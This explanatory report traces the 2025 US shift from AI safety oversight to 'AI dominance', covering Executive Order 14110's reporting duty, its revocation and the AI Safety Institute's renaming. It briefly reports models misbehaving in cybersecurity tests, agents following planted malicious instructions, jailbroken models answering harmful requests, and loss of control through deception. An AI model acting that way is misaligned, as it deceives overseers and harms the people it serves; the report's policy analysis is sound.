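# The 2025 US federal shift from AI safety oversight toward AI dominance

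## What it takes for a government to act on a developer's risk disclosure

In 2025 the United States federal government shifted its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) from safety oversight to keeping American companies ahead of foreign rivals. On 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, his administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked many earlier orders, including Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2023 and which required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. The administration later renamed the government's AI Safety Institute, published an AI Action Plan and tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. The change particularly matters for companies that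 say their own models may be dangerous because, after the company itself, the federal government is best placed to act on the warning. Each of these measures may have removed the government's legal power to act, its willingness to act, or neither.

### What a risk disclosure looks like

A risk disclosure is a developer's statement, in public or to a government, that its model has or may have a dangerous capability or behaviour, or that the developer cannot rule this out. Most public disclosures about frontier models, the most capable of their time, appear in a system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre that studies AI security, treats such cards as an important means of public accountability.

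Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fair example of a developer's risk disclosure. Both names refer to one model, which Anthropic offers to the public with extra safeguards and to vetted users with fewer. The card is more than 200 pages long, but most of what would concern a government is in a few paragraphs at the front. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

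Developers may disclose risks they have not confirmed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* (February 2026) reported no definitive evidence that the coding model had reached the "High" level of cyber capability, but OpenAI applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out the possibility.

Statements like these are hard for an official to use. "High" is a level on OpenAI's own scale, and Anthropic uses a different one, so a reader has to learn each company's framework before knowing how worried to be. The statements also come late, since a card is normally published with the model. Even an earlier warning may leave little time to act. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out the top level of cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It released the model 27 days later,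 confirming in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had reached that level and describing the protections it had added.

### Four things a government needs

A government can act on a disclosure only if it has a way to learn of the risk, people who can check the claim, the legal power to order a correction or a halt, and the willingness to use that power.

Developers can already inform the government of risks with little effort by publishing them, but they choose what to publish and when. A legal duty to report removes part of that choice. Executive Order 14110, for instance, required companies to report training they had only planned. A confidential report can also include details that would be reckless to publish, such as how a tester got a model to help with a weapon.

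Checking a disclosure matters because a developer can overstate or understate a risk, and because developers mostly test their own products. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its September 2026 card in-house, though it also used outside testers. The researchers at Simula compared an earlier Anthropic card with cards from OpenAI and Google, but they assessed only the reporting and did not test the models. An official who has only the card can do little more. Testing a developer's claims requires access to the model, ideally a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it. It also requires specialists. Some of the relevant knowledge, especially about nuclear weapons, is classified, so government staff may be better placed than the company's own to run those tests.

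Depending on the law, an official might be able to demand more information, require a stronger safeguard, delay a release, or order a company to withdraw a model already in use. The power to demand information does not include the power to control the product. For example, the section on developers in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, told the Commerce Department to require "information, reports, or records" but did not authorize any official to block a model. If a company had reported that its model made biological weapons much easier to build, the department would have needed another law to order the company to do anything.

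Willingness is the hardest of the four to observe. When a power goes unused, officials may be reluctant to use it, or no case may have been serious enough to justify it. The best evidence comes from cases where officials had both a disclosure and a usable power and had to decide whether to act. They can have principled reasons for holding back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opponents of broad AI rules argue that the industry already regulates itself and that further rules would slow American firms while foreign competition is speeding up. Supporters answer that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and make the public readier to trust AI. An official persuaded by the opponents may choose not to act on a warning even with full authority to do so.

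Officials who want to act may find the power to do so in a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, although the country still had no general AI safety statute at the time. Legal power and willingness should therefore be examined separately in each case.

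### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

How long a legal power lasts depends on its source. A statute is a law that Congress passes and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can create an agency, give that agency authority over private companies and set penalties. It stays in force until a court strikes it down, a later statute changes it or it expires.

A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under authority from a statute, and it binds companies as law. The agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments first, and a court can set the rule aside if the agency skipped a required step. Withdrawing a finished regulation generally means repeating the procedure, so a new president cannot do it immediately.

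An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, an order has the force of law only when the president draws on a power that the Constitution grants or that Congress has delegated. A president who wants to control what private AI developers do therefore usually needs a statute that already allows it. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

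Courts can void an executive order that exceeds the president's authority. Richards cites a 1996 appeals court ruling against an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. A president also cannot use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated. Even after a president signs an order, its goal may not be met. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of the Guantánamo Bay detention facility. President Barack Obama signed an order in his first week in office as a step towards closing the facility, but it was still open in July 2024.

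The same ease that makes orders attractive makes them fragile. A new president can cancel a predecessor's order by signing another one, without asking Congress and without giving notice. Rules about union notices in federal contracts show how far this can go:

- In 1992 George H. W. Bush required contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union.
- Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993.
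- George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001.
- Obama revoked that one in 2009.

Congress can make an order harder to revoke by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with several sets of sanctions against Russia. The president must then follow the statute's procedure to end them. Congress never did this for Biden's Executive Order 14110, so Trump could revoke it on his own. Revoking an order leaves the statute it relied on in force. The government lost one particular use of the Defense Production Act when Trump revoked Biden's order, but the act remained law.

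### Voluntary agreements

A government can also ask developers for access to their models. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to study the models' capabilities and risks with the companies and to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding.

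An arrangement like this can provide a channel and give government testers something to test within months, whereas a statute might take years. But it gives nobody the power to halt a release, and it covers only the companies that agree to it. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 2024 agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Companies that expect bad test results have the strongest reason to decline, so voluntary access is least dependable for the companies the government most needs to test.

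### Preemption

States have their own legislatures, attorneys general and courts, so they can regulate a developer where the federal government lacks the power to. But federal law can preempt, or displace, those state rules under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law.

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides preemption into two main types. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers that federal law overrides state law, either because federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states, as the Supreme Court has found for nuclear safety, or because federal and state law conflict. They conflict if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.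 The purpose of Congress is the main test for both types. The Supreme Court has sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety, but it has applied that presumption inconsistently.

A president who wants to override state AI laws ordinarily needs an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. Congress has passed little on AI safety, so state laws on the subject have little federal law to conflict with.

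The general arguments over preemption apply to AI with little change. Companies that sell nationwide prefer one set of rules to fifty, and federal agencies can gather expertise that a state may lack. Defenders of state law value experimentation and closer democratic control, and they note that state courts can compensate people whom federal rules failed to protect. Both sides tend to overlook that Congress can preempt state rules without replacing them. When it deregulated airline fares in 1978, it also barred the states from regulating them. A similar law for AI safety would leave no government, state or federal, with specific power over a dangerous model, whereas a preemptive law that also imposed federal testing duties might protect the public better than before.

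### The position at the end of 2024

Near the end of Biden's term, Congress had passed no statute giving any agency broad authority over AI development or use. Members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but the Congressional Research Service counted fewer than 30 that had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defence legislation. A bipartisan House task force published 89 recommendations in December 2024, but it favoured an incremental approach through each sector's existing regulators. Some states had already passed binding AI laws. Colorado's May 2024 law centred on consumer protection, and two laws California enacted that September required developers to mark AI-generated output and disclose what data they had trained on. California's legislature also passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain large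 models to test them for safety before release and let the state's attorney general sue over specified critical harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Under Biden, federal oversight of AI rested on Executive Order 14110, the small and recently founded AI Safety Institute, and voluntary arrangements with companies. These gave the government a reasonable channel for learning about risks, through a reporting duty for the largest models and early access to those of two leading developers. The institute could do some checking, but it had no enforcement role. NIST described its job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. To order a halt, officials would have had to rely on general statutes that nobody had yet tried on an AI model. Biden's order committed the government to testing AI systems and reducing their risks before use, which is some evidence of willingness to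 act, but the administration never publicly faced the choice of whether to stop a release.

Most of the working parts of the system Trump inherited were therefore easy to remove. A president could cancel the reporting duty in a day, a commerce secretary could redirect the institute, and either side could let the agreements lapse. The federal government had never had an AI-specific power to halt a dangerous model.

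## The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 and its revocation in January 2025

The reporting duty that Trump cancelled on his first day came from section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. Biden used that section to place duties directly on the companies building the largest models. The full order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers topics from workers' rights to the government's own use of AI.

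### Who had to report, and what

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Any company that was developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or had shown that it intended to, had to give the government information on a continuing basis. To meet the order's definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights) and be useful in many settings. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were helping non-experts build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control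 through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if it had safeguards.

Developers had to report any current or planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held a model's weights and how they guarded the weights. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. Finally, developers had to submit the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, and describe what they had done to reduce the risks.

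NIST had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. This left a gap, because a developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had no result to report.

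The order separately required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to disclose the cluster's location and total computing power. It also directed Commerce to propose rules that would have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Biden based the cloud rules on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers during a declared national emergency.

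The reporting duty gave no official the power to block a model. Developers did not need permission to start training and did not have to delay a release, even if test results were alarming.

### How the thresholds worked

Nobody can be sure how dangerous a model will be before building it, so the duty to report planned training needed a simpler trigger, and the order used computing power. It left the exact conditions to the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and set interim thresholds. The duty covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

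The reporting duty covered a cluster if its machines were in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training is slower than the theoretical maximum, but the cluster's owner could still train a reportable model in about a month. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who was able to train such a model, including companies that had announced no plans to do so.

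Engineers usually estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Commerce's draft reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), also counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations.

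| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes, barely |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

A developer could cross the threshold just by training for longer, as the example of the 400-billion-parameter model shows. The model's dangers do not change at that point. The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

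A fixed computing threshold can also become outdated. In September 2024, Commerce noted that the threshold exceeded the computing used for "all or virtually all models in use", so it was meant for the next generation of models. But as training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so an unchanged threshold could miss dangerous models.

However, the order told the Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly, so the Secretary could have lowered the threshold. The phrase "technical conditions" may even have been broad enough to allow a test of what a model can do, which is the approach Trump took for cyber capabilities in Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. An outdated threshold would have been a good reason to revise the figure rather than to conclude that the duty could not cover newer models.

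### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau later called this a "pilot survey" in its announcement of the draft rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

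The companies' filings are secret because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. The bureau confirmed that it had collected information the order called for, but it named no companies and described no results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any developer gave the government a warning that it left out of its public system card.

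The order called for continuing reports, which a single survey could not provide, so the bureau proposed a regulation in September 2024. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run or new cluster above the thresholds that it had started or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to fix any incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that stopped doing reportable work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing reports.

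Besides the training plans, weights and red-team results listed in the order, the draft covered "other information" about a model's safety and reliability, and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. Officials could have used this wording to ask about almost anything in a system card, and about things a company had decided not to publish. The draft also changed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the condition that all the machines be in one data centre.

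The draft kept the 10^26 threshold for models but might have covered some smaller ones indirectly. A company that bought a large new cluster would also have been asked about its dual-use foundation models, which are defined without a computing threshold. But the bureau wrote that it intended the rule for models that met its technical conditions, so a company could have argued that a smaller model was exempt.

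The reporting burden looks modest. The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them wealthy, and estimated a combined 5,000 hours of work a year for all new respondents, about the working time of two or three full-time employees. However, an agency has an interest in keeping such an estimate low.

Some groups that supported reporting thought the draft relied too heavily on what companies chose to tell the government. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a Future of Life Institute submission, asked for fuller quarterly reports that would represent red-team results more accurately, and for a confidential channel for workers to report concerns. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, similarly proposed a voluntary route for company staff and third parties. Either change would have helped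 with a weakness of the order itself, which gave officials no independent way to learn of a test that a company had failed to mention.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. By the end of the year the rule had reached the last stage before becoming binding, according to the list of pending regulations in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

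### Two orders in four days

Trump's Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), ended the reporting duty by revoking Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, though people often credit a different order. Biden's AI order was the 59th of 78 items on its list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section attacked Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate and did not mention AI.

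Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. It set the dominance policy, ordered an action plan within 180 days and dealt with what remained of Biden's programme. It can be mistaken for the order that revoked Executive Order 14110, because its introduction, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But its working provisions refer to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. The summary in Tech Policy Press' policy tracker entry, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats the broader wording and credits Executive Order 14179 with revoking plans and actions set through Biden's order.

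Revoking an order does not automatically undo everything agencies have done under it, so both of Trump's orders set up reviews. Executive Order 14148 required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review actions taken under all 78 revoked items. Executive Order 14179 required a separate review for AI, led by the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser.

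The AI review required officials to identify any action under Biden's order that was inconsistent with the dominance policy or might present an obstacle to it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind that action where the law allowed. If this took time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. An official could have argued that reports about biological weapons served the dominance policy, since it listed national security among its aims. But anyone who wanted to keep a rule that slowed developers down had to justify it.

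### What ended and what survived

The clearest result of the review was new guidance on the government's own use of AI. Executive Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it. The White House released the new versions on 7 April 2025, two weeks after the deadline. They affected federal agencies and their suppliers. The government had not used either of the original memos to learn about dangerous models from their developers.

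The draft reporting rule remained on Commerce's spring 2025 agenda after the order behind it was revoked. That September, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported that the agenda listed the rule as awaiting its final version. This probably reflects bureaucratic delay more than any plan to revive the rule, since the draft cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority. By 2026, the rule did not appear among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The digest covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission does not prove that Commerce formally withdrew the draft.

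The plan for cloud providers also appears to have been dropped. A rule with a matching title was on the agenda at the end of 2024 but not on the one published in September 2025.

Commerce also abandoned a related but stronger rule. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it had issued export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers do not publish them. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out that the rule, like Executive Order 14110, used training compute to decide which models it covered. The rule would have restricted where a developer could send a powerful model, whereas the reporting duty only required the developer to describe it. On 13 May Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule. Officials had instructions not to enforce it even before the formal notice, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce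 Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

The bureau kept its authority to survey industry after the revocation. That authority came from the Defense Production Act, through an order that President Obama signed in 2012 and that Trump did not revoke in January 2025. Both of Trump's January orders also state that they do not impair any authority the law grants to an agency. Commerce could therefore still have sent AI developers another mandatory survey, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so, and Trump had made plain that he wanted fewer burdens on developers.

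The survey answers also remained under the Act's confidentiality rules, and neither order required Commerce to destroy or return them. But they described the industry in early 2024, so they soon lost most of their value. The survey power is less permanent than an ordinary statute because Congress has to keep renewing the Defense Production Act. The Act was due for renewal in 2025, and Congress had let it lapse once before, in 1990.

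### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Some critics thought Biden lacked the authority to impose the duty. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argued that he had stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so the government could get industry to produce what the military needed. Later presidents used it for minerals, the Trans-Alaska pipeline, vaccines and ventilators, all cases where the country needed more of something. AI was not in short supply, and Biden was using the Act to collect information to prepare for possible future harms.

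Mehra accepted that the Act's wording on information is broad, since it lets the president demand whatever reports are "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. But the Act's purpose is the national defence, which it defines to include military production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. In Mehra's view, concerns about bias, jobs and disinformation do not fit that definition, and the reports looked more like groundwork for future regulation. Mehra also warned in the brief that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress handed over a power of great economic or political significance without clearly saying so.

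Commerce had defended its authority in the draft rule four months earlier. The Act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau argued that manufacturers of aircraft, missiles, satellites and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The bureau said the government also needed to prepare for hostile states or terrorists using the models to develop weapons.

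Commerce has the better case on the duty as Biden wrote it. The passages about bias and jobs that Mehra quoted come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to the national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it singled out concerned such things as biological weapons and software flaws. Mehra also thought courts would probably defer to an order that required companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Much of section 4.2 could be rewritten in those terms without changing what companies had to report.

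The objection is stronger against the permanent system that Commerce proposed. A quarterly duty with no end date looks more like ordinary supervision than an industry study, and ordinary supervision normally needs its own law. Mehra cited the 1996 ruling against Clinton's order on contractors who replaced strikers, which required a clear connection between a president's order and the aims of the statute behind it. A judge could have found that connection for a survey on weapons risks but doubted it for a catch-all question about "safety and reliability". The argument about cost is weaker, since Mehra gave no figure and Commerce's estimate was small.

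Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on whether the Act authorized the reporting duty. If Commerce was right, a later president can restore the duty without new legislation, as long as the Act remains in force. If Mehra was right, a developer might have defeated the duty in court even if Trump had left it in place.

### Did the revocation matter if the duty was only to report?

Trump's revocation arguably changed little. Biden's order gave the government no power to block a model's release, and Commerce had carried out only one survey and never started the quarterly reporting system. The largest developers were already publishing system cards, and two had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

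But a report can be useful even if the official who receives it cannot issue an order. Officials can use what they learn to warn other agencies, prepare defences or decide that an existing law applies, but only if they know the model exists. The reporting duty also covered information that companies have good reason to keep out of system cards, such as how they protect their weights, and it applied to every developer above the threshold, including those that would never have reported voluntarily.

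The reporting duty's greatest advantage was early notice. Under the draft rule, a company planning to start a large training run in September 2025 would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, before the model existed. OpenAI's public warning about Astra in 2026 came 27 days before the release. An official with five months' notice can hire specialists, arrange tests or ask Congress for help, none of which is easy in 27 days.

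The system would have worked less well for unexpected discoveries. Suppose a company answered the bureau's spring questions in mid-May and discovered a dangerous capability the next day. Its next notice would not have been due until 15 July, and it would then have had 30 days to answer a new set of questions, so officials might not have learned of the discovery until mid-August. The draft did not require the company to report sooner or to hold back the model in the meantime.

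The government therefore lost a promising source of early information when the order was revoked, although the reporting system was unfinished and needed a better threshold and faster reporting of new dangers. Trump's orders removed the requirement that Commerce question developers but left it free to ask the same questions under the Defense Production Act.

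## The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had the main responsibility for checking developers' claims about their models. It remained in place after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its mission. It still tests frontier models and now has agreements with more developers, but it has struggled to keep a director, and the White House has restricted what it can publish.

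### An office that could test but not regulate

Commerce created AISI in November 2023 to carry out work that Biden's order had given the department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). It placed the institute inside NIST, which had about 3,400 employees. Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute or defining its tasks, so a commerce secretary could redirect it without anyone else's approval. Its staff also had little job security, since in early 2025 most were still on probation, which usually covers an employee's first year in a federal agency. Even in 2026, the institute's regular budget was only $10 million a year.

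Under the voluntary 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST planned for the institute to work closely with Britain's AI Safety Institute when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

AISI never had regulatory power, so a company could ignore its suggestions or release a model before AISI had finished testing it. Even the mandatory reports under Biden's order went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, not to AISI.

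### Threatened cuts in early 2025

AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, the administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees, mostly probationary staff. Fortune (2025) called the institute "effectively done for".

In early March, however, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the office had so far escaped the cuts threatened by DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team. It credited resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. AISI was also gaining partners. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, had announced a joint research agreement with AISI in February, and even Musk's own company, xAI, had signed an agreement.

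In March, before the institute's name changed, Wired reported that NIST had sent a revised agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with AISI. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

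Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which standards he meant, since AISI had issued no regulations and its guidelines were voluntary.

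The practical part of the statement lists six tasks. The table compares them with the three goals in AISI's Strategic Vision of May 2024 and with NIST's description of the institute in August 2024.

| AISI in 2024 | CAISI in June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Advance the science of AI safety | Develop ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems | Kept, but for security |
| Articulate, demonstrate and disseminate the practices of AI safety | Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Kept, but for security |
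| Support institutions that coordinate AI safety protocols | Coordinate evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Narrowed to the US government |
| Address the risks posed by advanced AI systems | Focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Narrowed |
| Test major models under voluntary agreements | Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations | Kept |
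| Help accelerate safe AI innovation in the US and around the world | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure US dominance of international standards | Replaced |
| No equivalent | Compare US and adversary systems and track the adoption of foreign AI | Added |
| No equivalent | Look for backdoors, covert malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Added |

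The word "safety" appears in Lutnick's statement only as part of the old name. The statement also omits work on labelling AI-generated content, which, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, Kelly had emphasised in 2024. Innovation was already a theme at AISI, whose Strategic Vision had argued that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation.

The word "demonstrable" in Lutnick's statement probably matters most. Testers can demonstrate a cyber risk by giving a model a practice network to attack. Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it, is much harder to demonstrate before it happens. Officials could cite Lutnick's wording to leave out loss of control, or include it on the grounds that "such as" makes the three subjects examples. The statement mentions covert, malicious behaviour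 only in adversaries' AI, whereas Biden's order had listed evading human control through deception as a danger of any dual-use foundation model, wherever its developer was based.

Lutnick's list of six tasks is still in force. After Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reports on the change in terminology at NASA. NIST's web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

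### What CAISI has published

Most of CAISI's published evaluations concern Chinese models, which the July 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to study. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's weakest area was security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

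These figures can help a business choose a model, and Lutnick used them to declare that "American AI dominates". They are less useful for judging the risks of American models, which were mainly a baseline for comparison.

A second large evaluation is more relevant to risk disclosures because CAISI checked a developer's own claims. DeepSeek's test results showed its V4 Pro model to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, rated it as equal to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to a set of tests in advance, so it could not pick those that made DeepSeek look bad. Some of the tests were not public, which made it less likely that the model had trained on the answers.

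To combine the results, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

probability of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of success. CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task where the DeepSeek model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Because the score averages over many subjects, a model could rank low overall and still be dangerous in one of them.

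The Chinese models improved quickly. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called Moonshot's model the most capable from China at the time of its release in November 2025. By July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated another Chinese model's cyber capabilities as equal to those of an Anthropic model released only four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Better safeguards would have achieved little, because anyone can download the model's weights and run it without safeguards.

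CAISI and its British counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it access to the network. By the same measure, the American models were considerably more dangerous, but the report was about a Chinese model and included their results only for comparison.

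The partnership with Scale produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected them to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. The government chose chemistry as the subject, so officials were still interested in this part of AISI's work.

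### Agreements with American developers

CAISI does most of its work on American models in private. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. NIST said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

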